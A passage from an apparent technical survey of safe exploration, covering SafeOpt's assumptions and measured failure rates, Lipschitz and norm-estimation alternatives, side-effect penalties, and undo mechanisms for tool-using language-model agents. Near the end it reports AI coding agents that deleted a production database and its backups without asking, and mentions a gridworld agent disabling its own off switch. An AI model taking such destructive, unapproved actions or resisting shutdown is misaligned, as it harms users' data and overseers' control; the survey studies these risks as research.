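| Bıyık and colleagues | Seed set with known routes; Lipschitz constants of the dynamics | Unknown, deterministic | No | The agent can always get back, with certainty; full exploration not promised |
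| Roderick and colleagues (ASE) | Communicating seed set; rewards; analogies; smallest possible transition probability | Unknown, random | No | With high probability, no dangerous action in a run of any length; near-best reward on all but a limited number of steps |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Controller that works near the target; Lyapunov function; approximate model; Lipschitz constants and norm bound | Partly unknown, deterministic | Not for safety; full exploration assumes that the agent can get to any certified state | With high probability, the system never leaves the region from which the controller can bring it back |
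| Prajapat and colleagues | Exact dynamics; terminal safe set; norm bound for the safety function | Known, deterministic, continuous | No | With high probability, no collision, and full exploration in limited time |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | A safe control and a resetting control; smoothness and norm bounds | Unknown, random | Yes, after every run, by an outside mechanism that works only in the reset region | Each control is safe at each moment with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and ends in the reset region with probability $1-\xi$ |
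| *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (SOOPER) | Cautious policy; Lipschitz constants and norm bound | Unknown, random | Yes, after every episode, as part of the problem definition | With high probability, expected cost within budget in every episode; regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes |
| Wachi and colleagues (ST-SafeMDP) | Exact transitions; safe seed set; norm bound; Lipschitz constants for space and time | Known, deterministic; safety changes gradually | No | Each certified move is safe with high probability; no promise that one will always exist |

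## Can the assumptions be checked before exploration begins?

Before the first trial, SafeOpt's user must supply a safe seed set, a kernel, a bound on the RKHS norm, a Lipschitz constant and a description of the measurement noise. The safety theorem assumes that all five are correct. If one is wrong, the algorithm still runs and still certifies points as safe, so the user has to judge the inputs in advance.

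The seed set is usually the easiest assumption to check, because a machine that already works has at least one setting that someone has used without harm. The user can also study the noise without risk by repeating a seed setting many times, although no number of repeats proves that a larger error can't occur.

The kernel, the norm bound and the Lipschitz constant are harder to check, because they describe the function at settings that nobody has tried. Recent work such as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes a known norm bound.

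### A constant in place of the proven width

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined implementations of SafeOpt and its relatives. As far as they knew, every implementation had replaced the overcautious width that the proof requires, usually with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, as in SafeMDP's Mars experiment. This removes the guarantee but could still be harmless in practice, so they tested it on artificial functions whose true values they knew.

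They generated 100 functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each. With intervals of two standard deviations on each side, about 27% of cases had at least one point where the function left its interval. The rate varied greatly between functions.

A function that leaves its interval doesn't always cause an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt. On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with the constant 2 broke the safety limit, while none did with the proven width and the true norm. The average failure rate across all 100 functions with the constant 2 was 3.95%.

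The proven width they used is

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\left(I_t + \frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}.$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the number of standard deviations on each side (earlier formulas used $\sqrt{\beta_t}$), $B$ is the norm bound, $R$ limits the noise, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the GP assumes. $K_t$ is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points, $I_t$ is the identity matrix, and $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. A program can compute $\beta_t$ from the data once it has $B$. Because the formula adds $B$ directly, a bound of 10 requires an interval of at least 10 standard deviations on each side, five times the commonly used value of 2.

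The next table gives their results for all 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. Performance is the value of the recommended decision as a share of the best possible value, with both measured from the safety threshold.

| Width used in SafeOpt | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
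| Proven formula, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| Proven formula, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Proven formula, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

### Why nobody can simply choose a safe norm bound

The program used the correct formula, but its norm bound of 2.5 was too low, which made every interval 7.5 standard deviations too narrow on each side. On the worst function, 1,338 of 10,000 runs were unsafe, whereas the chosen $\delta$ of 0.01 allowed for about 100.

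A generous bound avoids this but can stop exploration. Suppose the seed's value is 0.5 above the threshold and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1. After $n$ measurements of the seed, its standard deviation is about $0.1/\sqrt{n}$. SafeOpt can certify a neighbour only once the lower half of the confidence interval is smaller than that 0.5 margin. Ignoring the noise term in the formula, this takes more than 4 measurements if $B$ is 10, about 16 if $B$ is 20, and about 400 if $B$ is 100. An engineer limited to 20 trials would use most of them on the seed if $B$ is 20, and all of them if $B$ is 100.

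It is also hard to tell what counts as a generous bound on the RKHS norm. Mathematicians have several formulas for the norm, but the general ones require the function's exact values and tend to give lower bounds, whereas safety requires an upper bound. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers can't currently derive a reliable bound from what they usually know about a machine.

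Estimating the norm by experiment is circular because the experiments have to be safe, and SafeOpt can't determine which experiments are safe without the norm. Trying several constants and keeping one that causes no accidents has the same problem, because any accidents would happen during the tuning.

Even a large amount of safe data can be misleading, because a function often changes fastest where it is unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by $a$ at every step. Over 100,000 steps, the distance shrinks to almost nothing if $a = 0.9999$ but grows by a factor of about 22,000 if $a = 1.0001$. An agent that had tried only values below 1 would have seen the distance shrink every time.

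The kernel raises similar difficulties. Its length scale sets the distance over which values stay similar in the GP model, and a length scale that is too long makes the GP overconfident. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a length scale four times too long and report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. An average can't exceed the worst case, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Both are far above the 1% that the theorem allows. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, made the length scale three times too long. For a considerable part of the run, more than 30% of the trials SafeOpt had made so far were unsafe.

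### Safety from a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy is Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, or LoSBO. It keeps the GP for choosing which certified setting to try next, but the GP has no say in what counts as certified. After measuring $y_t$ at setting $x_t$, LoSBO certifies every setting $x$ that satisfies

$$y_t - E - L\,d(x_t,x) \ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. This is SafeOpt's certification test with $y_t - E$ in place of the lower end of the GP's interval. The true value at $x_t$ can't be below $y_t - E$, so a badly chosen GP can't cause a false certificate.

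If the seed set, $L$ and $E$ are right, LoSBO guarantees that every trial is safe, with no failure probability. SafeOpt's 2015 theorem already required all three, so LoSBO drops assumptions without adding any. The user may adjust the GP's kernel and interval width freely during the run, since a poor choice can only slow exploration.

There is no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it sometimes doesn't. It did well in their tests, where no runs were unsafe, performance was 90.9%, and only 0.018% of runs never started. But they set $L$ by evaluating the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%, which no real user can do.

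Critics have focused on the Lipschitz constant. Tokmak and colleagues say that estimating it is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm, and *PACSBO* calls the task "a delicate problem in itself". *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) agrees that an upper bound is "not trivial" to determine in practice. Murali and colleagues, whose method needs the constant, reply that it can be more intuitive to estimate from data than the norm.

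The reply is partly convincing. An engineer can estimate how many extra centimetres a car might drift if a steering parameter changes by a tenth, and can defend the estimate with physics or a simulator. Colleagues can dispute that estimate, but they could hardly dispute the claim that a norm is below 10. Still, being able to discuss a number doesn't make it correct. Fiedler and colleagues accept that estimating the Lipschitz constant $L$ from trials is circular too. A function that jumps, as when a robot suddenly tips over, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

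Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to several safety limits and used it to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a test track. The car reached about 55 km/h on the straights. It had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path, and to turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second after a simulated sideways disturbance of 1 metre. Starting from a cautious setting, they tuned one parameter in 15 trials and improved performance by 70%. They then tuned three parameters in 13 trials and improved performance by 28% over that experiment's starting point. None of the 28 trials broke a limit.

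Menn and colleagues took the Lipschitz constants from expert knowledge and simulation. For the turning limit they used 3 in their simulation study and 1.5 on the car, so the choice left a lot of room for judgement. During the test, faults in the communication protocol also gave the algorithm false measurements. They describe the method as robust to these faults, but the theorem covers only errors below $E$, and a corrupted measurement can be off by any amount. The 28 trials without a failure don't confirm the assumptions either. If the trials were independent, a method that failed 10% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 28.

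### Learning the norm along the way

Other researchers keep the norm but let the algorithm estimate it. The norm of the GP's prediction is an unsafe estimate because, as *PACSBO* shows, it approaches the true norm from below. PACSBO instead generates thousands of random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise. It then requires its norm bound to exceed the average norm of these functions by a statistical margin. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required bound fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

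PACSBO's estimate of the norm works if the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the true norm, which PACSBO assumes. The assumption can fail if the true norm is very large, there are few measurements, and the user has limited the random functions' coefficients too tightly. PACSBO's theorem covers only the norm estimate, and the paper leaves a proof of safety to later work.

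Tokmak and colleagues supplied that proof in 2025. Their algorithm sorts the random functions by norm and takes a value near the top of the list. With 1,000 functions and the settings in their experiments, roughly 8% of the functions exceed that value. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two. They also compared their method with SafeOpt on a function of norm 5. SafeOpt failed with a norm bound of 1 and did not find the best setting in time with a bound of 25. Their own method stayed safe and found the best setting.

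Tokmak and colleagues' theorem assumes that the true norm is like another draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms. Nobody can verify this for a single real machine. They acknowledge that the assumption amounts to having a "sampling oracle" and puts a prior belief on the unknown function. The user now has to choose how to generate the random functions instead of guessing the norm.

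*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* makes that choice explicit by having the user specify a random model of the unknown function, which may include jumps. The algorithm draws many functions that fit the data, and its interval for each setting runs from the lowest drawn value to the highest. The paper classifies earlier methods for estimating norms and Lipschitz constants as either heuristic or valid only on average over functions, with no worst-case guarantee. Its own method also lacks a worst-case guarantee. Research on estimating the norm continues as well, as in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

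### Accepting a set share of failures

Zhang and colleagues make no assumptions about the safety function, but allow some unsafe trials, up to a share $\alpha$ that the user chooses, such as 10%. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust uncertainty intervals according to how often they have been wrong.

SAFE-BOCP keeps a running score that rises after each unsafe trial and falls after each safe one. The higher the score, the wider the intervals. If the score reaches a set threshold, the intervals become infinitely wide and only the seed set remains available until the score falls. When measurements are exact, this ensures that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the trials is unsafe, whatever the function looks like. When they are noisy, the algorithm counts any measurement too close to the safety limit as a failure, and the guarantee holds with a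 probability that the user chooses.

In one test, the algorithm recommended films, and a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe. A viewer can tolerate five poor films in 50, but the same guarantee is nearly worthless for a machine that a single unsafe trial would destroy, because the algorithm becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. The tolerated share of unsafe trials can't be zero unless the algorithm never leaves the seed set.

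| Method | Assumption removed | Assumptions kept or added | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with the proven width | None | Seed set, kernel, norm bound, Lipschitz constant, limit on noise | All trials of a run are safe with probability $1-\delta$ |
| LoSBO | Kernel and norm bound | Seed set, Lipschitz constant, largest possible noise | Every trial is safe, with certainty |
| *PACSBO* | Norm bound known in advance | Seed set, kernel, limit on noise; random functions have a large enough average norm | The norm estimate is high enough with a chosen probability; safety not proved |
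| Tokmak and colleagues | Norm bound known in advance, separate Lipschitz constant | Seed set, kernel, limit on noise; true norm resembles the random functions' norms | All trials of a run are safe with a chosen probability |
| *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* | Norm bound and Lipschitz constant | Seed set, correct random models of the function and the noise | Each trial is safe with a chosen probability |
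| Zhang and colleagues | Everything about the safety function | Seed set; limit on how often large noise occurs | At most a share $\alpha$ of trials is unsafe |

### One trial, one run, a hundred runs

The guarantees in the last column cover different stretches of time. SafeOpt's $\delta$ limits the chance of any unsafe trial in a whole run, so a $\delta$ of 0.01 means that chance is at most 1%. The function-based method guarantees safety separately for each trial, with a required probability of 90% in its test on a real pendulum. If failures were independent and occurred as often as that allows, a run of 20 trials would be entirely safe only 12% of the time. The pendulum stayed within its limits in all 20 trials, but the theorem didn't guarantee that. Tokmak and colleagues' theorem covers the whole run, but with the settings in their experiments it guarantees safety with a probability of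 only $0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 89%, subject to a further 1% chance that the random functions were unrepresentative.

Even when a guarantee covers a whole run, the risk of failure builds up over many runs. If each of 100 independent runs has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose each run independently has a 1% chance of failing. If a failure only wastes an afternoon, 100 runs waste one afternoon on average, and the engineer can widen the intervals before the next run. If it destroys the machine, all later runs are lost, along with any chance to learn from the mistake. A company that gives one run to each of 100 robots keeps 99 of them on average, but a company that has to make all 100 runs with a single robot has only a 37% chance of finishing with a working robot.

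One solution is to set a limit for the total risk and divide it among the runs. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even if the runs aren't independent. If run $k$ is allowed a failure probability of $0.006/k^2$, the sum stays below 1% however many runs there are. In SafeOpt, reducing $\delta$ this way widens the confidence intervals only moderately, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. For example, if $R/\sqrt{\lambda}$ is 1 and the logarithm of the determinant is 10, the noise term in the width is 5.4 standard deviations at $\delta = 0.01$ and 7.0 at the value of $\delta$ for the hundredth run.

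Methods that rely on random sampling need many more samples to achieve a lower risk. In one example from the function-based study, the standard theorem required 21,338 random functions for a 10% failure probability, though a refinement reduced this to 674. To limit the risk over 20 trials to 1%, each trial would need a failure probability of 0.05%, for which the standard theorem requires more than four million functions.

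Lowering $\delta$ doesn't reduce the risk that the inputs are wrong. If an engineer is only 95% sure that the norm bound is high enough, lowering $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% raises the overall assurance from about 94% to just under 95%. Repeated runs don't average this error out, because they all use the same bound on the same machine. With the constant 2, SafeOpt failed in 3.95% of runs on average over Fiedler and colleagues' 100 functions. At that rate, a machine would have a 67% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. If the machine behaved like the worst of those functions, the chance would be 3%.

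## Does a way back mean that no lasting harm was done?

A theorem about returning home concerns states in a model, and the model may leave out damage. Suppose the rover drives from the base to the flat, where a rock crushes the spectrometer under its chassis, and then drives back. If the state records only position, the rover has returned to its starting state, so the trip passes Moldovan and Abbeel's test of δ-safety at any level.

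The rover's own data may reveal the omission. If the mission rewards spectrometer readings, the rover earned a reward at the base before the trip and earns none there afterwards. In an MDP the reward depends only on the current state and action, so position alone can't be the full state. But if the rover had instead crushed a seismometer belonging to another mission, its movements and rewards would be unchanged. The position-only model would still predict everything the rover observes, so no amount of exploration would reveal the harm.

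### The more the state records, the less the agent can undo

Adding the spectrometer's condition to the state fixes the first example. No path leads from "broken" to "working", so the drive over the rock now fails the test.

The same reasoning calls for adding wheel wear, any propellant burned and the time to the state, since the rover can't reverse any of them. With time in the state, no state occurs twice, so the MDP can't be ergodic. Even a rover that never leaves the base can't return to "at the base, at noon" once noon has passed. With a 1% chance of recall at each step, that rover's safety level is 0.01, the chance that the recall comes before its first step.

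The designer therefore faces a dilemma, and each side of it requires a different state description:

- To keep exact return possible, the state must omit whatever every action uses up, such as time, fuel and tread. A guarantee of return doesn't cover anything omitted, so the designer has to know in advance which lasting changes would be harmful and include those.
- To be sure that no harm is hidden, the state must include everything. The designer then has to give up exact return and ask for something weaker.

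One weaker requirement is to return to any of a set of acceptable states, such as "at the base, with a working spectrometer and at least 40 units of propellant, at any time". If the rover starts with 100 units and each trip burns one, it can make 60 trips. The designer still has to decide which conditions to set, but can now require a minimum amount of fuel without forbidding the first drive.

In their theory of AI agents that use software tools, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026, *Revisable by Design*) explicitly leave the computing and time an agent has spent out of the state, because neither can be recovered and neither affects the decision about what to undo. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a user who needed the result by noon would have counted the time.

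### Harm and irreversibility are separate questions

Even with a good state description, a change can be irreversible or harmful without being both. The table shows what happens in each case if the agent must always be able to restore the starting state.

| Case | Example | Effect of requiring a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and irreversible | The rover crushes its spectrometer | It must avoid the rock |
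| Harmful but reversible | The rover parks where it shades another rover's solar panel, and drives off a day later | It may park there |
| Harmless but irreversible | The rover drills into a rock to collect the sample its mission needs | It may not drill |
| Irreversible whatever the agent does | A customer at a conveyor-belt restaurant eats the sushi while a robot crosses the room | No policy passes, unless the robot can stop the customer from eating |

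The requirement gives the right answer only for the spectrometer. The shaded rover lost a day's work, and a model that compares only the states before and after parking leaves out this loss. Drilling is harmless here because the mission wants the sample, but an identical hole in a rock that another team had reserved would be harmful. Reversibility alone can't distinguish the two holes, so the agent also needs information about what people want.

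The sushi example comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They also describe an agent that has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A rule that the starting state must stay reachable would forbid the omelette however large the reward. They therefore replace the rule with a price:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

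Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the agent's state has departed from it, and $\beta$ scales the penalty for this departure. The agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward exceeds the penalty, but it won't break a vase just to save a second.

### Counting the states an action closes off

The obvious choice for $d$ is how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

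$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 1$, this is the highest achievable probability of ever getting there. The unreachability of the baseline is then $1 - R(s_t;s'_t)$. It jumps to its maximum of 1 after any irreversible step, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred.

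Relative reachability instead looks at every state $y$ in the model and averages how much harder each has become to reach. With $x$ for the agent's present state, $b$ for the baseline and $n$ for the number of states, the penalty is

$$d_{RR}(x;b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(b;y) - R(x;y)\big).$$

Suppose the state records whether the spectrometer works and how many units of propellant remain, from 0 to 100. That makes 202 states. A rover with a working spectrometer and a full tank can reach all of them, because it can burn propellant or break the spectrometer. The table compares this rover with one that has done nothing, using $\gamma_r = 1$.

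| What the rover does | States still reachable | Unreachability of the baseline | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Burns one unit of propellant | 200 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Crushes the spectrometer | 101 | 1 | 0.500 |
| Both | 100 | 1 | 0.505 |

This eases the dilemma considerably. The designer can include fuel in the state, and a short drive then receives a penalty of 0.01 instead of counting as a total failure. The designer can also include time if the baseline is what would have happened had the rover done nothing, because the clock advances equally whether or not the rover acts.

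The penalty still depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the model distinguishes nine ways for the spectrometer to be broken, none of which can turn into another, the penalty for the same accident is 0.9 instead of 0.5. The penalty also grows more slowly as the damage accumulates. With a hundred vases that the agent can break but not mend, each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the first adds 0.5 to the penalty and the other 99 together add less than that. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them. This would correct the problem, but someone would have to determine the weights.

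With $\gamma_r = 1$, relative reachability also doesn't penalize harm that the agent can undo, such as shading the other rover's panel. It discourages lasting damage but doesn't guarantee against it, because $d_{RR}$ never exceeds 1, so a reward greater than $\beta$ can outweigh the penalty for any amount of destruction in a single step.

### Compared with what?

The baseline matters as much as the measure. If it is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every lasting change in the world, including those it didn't cause. In a simulated restaurant, agents using relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Agents using simple unreachability didn't do this, but only because they couldn't return to the starting state whatever they did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and couldn't affect their choices.

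Krakovna and colleagues' second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. In the do-nothing world the vase falls and breaks, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. With $\gamma_r$ below 1, agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break. With $\gamma_r = 1$ they left it off the belt, because moving the vase was reversible and so carried no penalty.

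The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized for each action only once, when it takes it, and gains nothing by reversing a rescue later. To catch delayed damage, such as the damage from putting a vase on the belt, the method compares what would happen in both cases if the agent did nothing from then on.

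Doing nothing isn't always a sensible standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent then wouldn't be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

They tested the combinations in small grid worlds with 20 random seeds each. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in the sushi and vase worlds and in a third, where the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box sideways was technically irreversible because the agent ended up on the other side, but pushing it into a corner closed off many more states. Unreachability didn't distinguish between these two moves and failed with every baseline.

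In a fourth world, the agent could disable its own off switch. An agent using the version of relative reachability given above, with the do-nothing baseline, disabled it. The formula penalizes only reductions in reachability, and an agent that stays on can reach more states than one that has been switched off.

These results are a proof of concept. Krakovna and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each world, picking the value that scored best on a measure of what the designers really wanted. A user without such a measure would have to guess $\beta$. The exact formula also requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical to compute for anything much larger than a gridworld.

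### Learning which actions can be reversed

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, avoid computing reachability by learning from the order of events. They define the degree of reversibility of action $a$ in state $s$ as the best achievable chance of returning to $s$ within $K$ steps:

$$\varphi_K(s,a) = \sup_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{return to } s \text{ within } K \text{ steps} \mid s, a).$$

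It is hard to calculate whether a change can be undone, so one method trains a neural network on an easier task. The network receives two observations from the same run, in random order, and predicts which came first. A whole vase always comes before a broken one, but a rover driving back and forth is about as likely to appear on the left first as on the right. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the change between the two observations is probably hard to undo.

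Let $\psi(s',s)$ be the probability that $s$ comes after $s'$ in a run that contains both. The learned reversibility score $\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a)$ is the average of $\psi(s',s)$ over the states $s'$ that the action may lead to. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi_\pi(s,a),$$

where $\varphi_\pi(s,a)$ is the chance of ever getting back to $s$ under the policy $\pi$ that produced the data. A score of 0.05 therefore means that this policy has at most a 10% chance of getting back.

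Safety would require the converse, that a high score implies a good chance of return, but this is false. Suppose every training run starts in a pit. The rover climbs to the rim on 1% of tries and otherwise sinks permanently into sand. From the rim it always drops back into the pit. A typical run that includes the rim goes pit, rim, pit, sand, so the rim comes after the pit in exactly half of the pit-rim pairs. The drop from the rim therefore scores 0.5, about the same as driving back and forth on level ground, although the rover has only a 1% chance of getting back up.

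A low score can also mislead, because it may reflect the policy rather than the environment. Grinsztajn and colleagues show that if the policy takes every action with probability at least $\rho$, then $\bar\varphi_\pi \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^K\varphi_K$. In the puzzle game Sokoban, one push that looks final takes at least 17 moves to undo. For an agent that picks among four moves at random, $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^{17}$ is about 3 in 100 billion. The bound therefore allows a tiny score even for a push that a skilled player could always reverse.

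The method still worked well in simulation. One version penalizes actions that look irreversible, and with it a standard learning agent learned to solve all 1,000 Sokoban levels in the test set. Another version rejects any action whose score is too low. After training on random runs that lasted 20 steps on average, it kept a random policy balancing a pole apparently indefinitely. In a world where walking on grass ruins it, an agent with this filter reached its goal without spoiling any grass during its own training. But the filter had learned from the runs of a random policy, which had to trample grass to supply the examples. That does no harm in a simulator, but on Mars somebody would have to provide records of past accidents.

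Later work has used similar estimates. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a learned classifier to help an agent decide when to ask for human help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) keeps a running score for each action, based on whether the agent returned to the same state within $K$ steps. Here too, the score depends on what the state description includes. If it included a clock, the agent could never return to the same state, and every action would score zero.

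### Undo for software agents

Exact return looks easier for software, because a computer can copy its own data. Many AI agents now consist of a language model that calls tools, for instance to edit a file, query a database or send an email. The system around the model can save a snapshot before a risky step and restore it later.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for exact restoration: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can already write that state back on its own, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper also sorts tool calls into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible".

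They then labelled 536 tools. By their draft labels, 203 change something, 115 of them irreversibly, and only 31 allow exact restoration. A review of 150 tools, including all 31, put only two in the restorable class. Sufi did the review, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, so these counts are rough. But they suggest that few actions that change anything can be undone exactly.

Researchers also classify the same action differently, depending on what they include in the state. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Zhai and colleagues count fetching a web page as having no effect on the world. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats the same request as irreversible if the agent has already read any data in the session and the destination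 is not on an approved list, because the request could leak that data.

This rule was checked against recorded attacks on agents. In all 29 runs where a successful attack could be linked to a particular action, the rule would have paused the agent before that action. A simpler rule that pauses only before changes would have done so in 18. In the other 11, the pause depended on treating a web request as a possible leak.

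Even on one machine, an undo command can miss part of the state. Git, a program that tracks versions of files, has a documented way to undo a saved change. When Waghmare and Sufi used it during an unfinished merge of two versions, it restored the files but not the record of the merge. Anyone who checked only the files would have concluded that the earlier state was fully restored, as with the rover and its spectrometer.

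### What a snapshot leaves in place

Restoring a snapshot can itself cause harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the original, which removed both the agent's mistake and the second writer's work. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged and left the decision to a person. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that someone had since added.

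Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause duplicate payments. Suppose an agent sends Bob $500 and then crashes. The system restores the agent to a point before the transfer, but the bank keeps its record. The agent now has no memory of a payment that did take place, which was never the case before the restore. So it pays again with a new reference number, and the bank accepts this as a separate transfer. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated services. All ten restores led to a duplicate payment, compared with none in ten runs without a restore.

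A restore can also bring back permissions. In the same tests, an agent regained an approval it had already used and used it again for a different action. The reuse worked when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

*ChronoMem* (2026) gives agents an undo function for their long-term memory but explicitly excludes effects on outside services. Restoring the agent is also not always enough to complete the task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 95 failed runs. They judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

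### The backup that went with the data

In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) traces the deletion to a routine task in a test environment, where the agent's login details didn't match. The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume without asking. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, that one request to the cloud provider removed the database and all the backups of that volume. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

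PocketOS had a way back until the agent acted. That wouldn't have satisfied SafeMDP's return condition, which requires a way back from the state that follows the action. *POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible a tool call is before allowing it, but the tested version compares the planned calls with the current state and doesn't simulate the complete state afterwards. A check like this could miss the loss, because the backups would still be in place just before the call that deletes them.

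Backups that survive may still be incomplete. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that another agent destroyed a database in July 2026 after confusing the live system with the test one, and that backups recovered only part of it. Trying to undo an error can also cause damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that tried to reverse an error by wiping a user's home directory, which it had mistaken for a temporary backup.

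### Which formal conditions can these systems meet?

Snapshots can make a limited part of the world ergodic. If the agent can restore a saved state from every state it can reach, it can get from any of these states to any other by restoring the saved one first. This holds only for what the snapshot covers, and only while the snapshot survives. If an operator has to restore it, the snapshot is a reset, like the one SafeOpt assumes between trials.

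A certified way back requires more, because the agent needs the means of return before it acts. *CoAgent* (2026) builds this into its tools. For a command that deletes a database, one part of the tool first saves the database's structure and contents, a second runs the command, and a third can undo it. Emails to outsiders and payments have no undo part, so the system holds them back until every agent ahead in its ordering has made its own work final.

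*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole tasks. The system makes changes to local files in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task is ready, it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards both. In 45 test tasks with a risk of harm, an ordinary agent broke the rules every time. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45.

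None of this amounts to a theorem like SafeMDP's. Waghmare and Sufi say that their software can require a saved copy but can't prove that the copy is complete or that nobody outside has noticed the change. The guarantee depends on somebody's description of what each tool affects, much as SafeOpt's depends on a Lipschitz constant. A snapshot also preserves any errors that were already there, so the starting set isn't automatically safe. Many systems lack rollback altogether. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, calls it "the rarest capability".

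An outbox also limits what the agent can learn, because an email held there gets no reply. An agent that needs a reply to finish its task has to send the email. A rollback can then restore the agent's files, but the recipient has already read the message.

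## What can still be guaranteed when some mistakes are final?

Some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending an email that the recipient then reads, or driving a Mars rover into a crater it can't leave. When mistakes can be final, the "Heaven or Hell" problem rules out any guarantee of high reward for an agent that starts with no knowledge and gets no help. Theorists have therefore asked how little help is enough. In most of their results, the agent has a mentor, a person or system it can ask which action to take. In others, the agent has no mentor but can decline to act.

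### Asking only now and then

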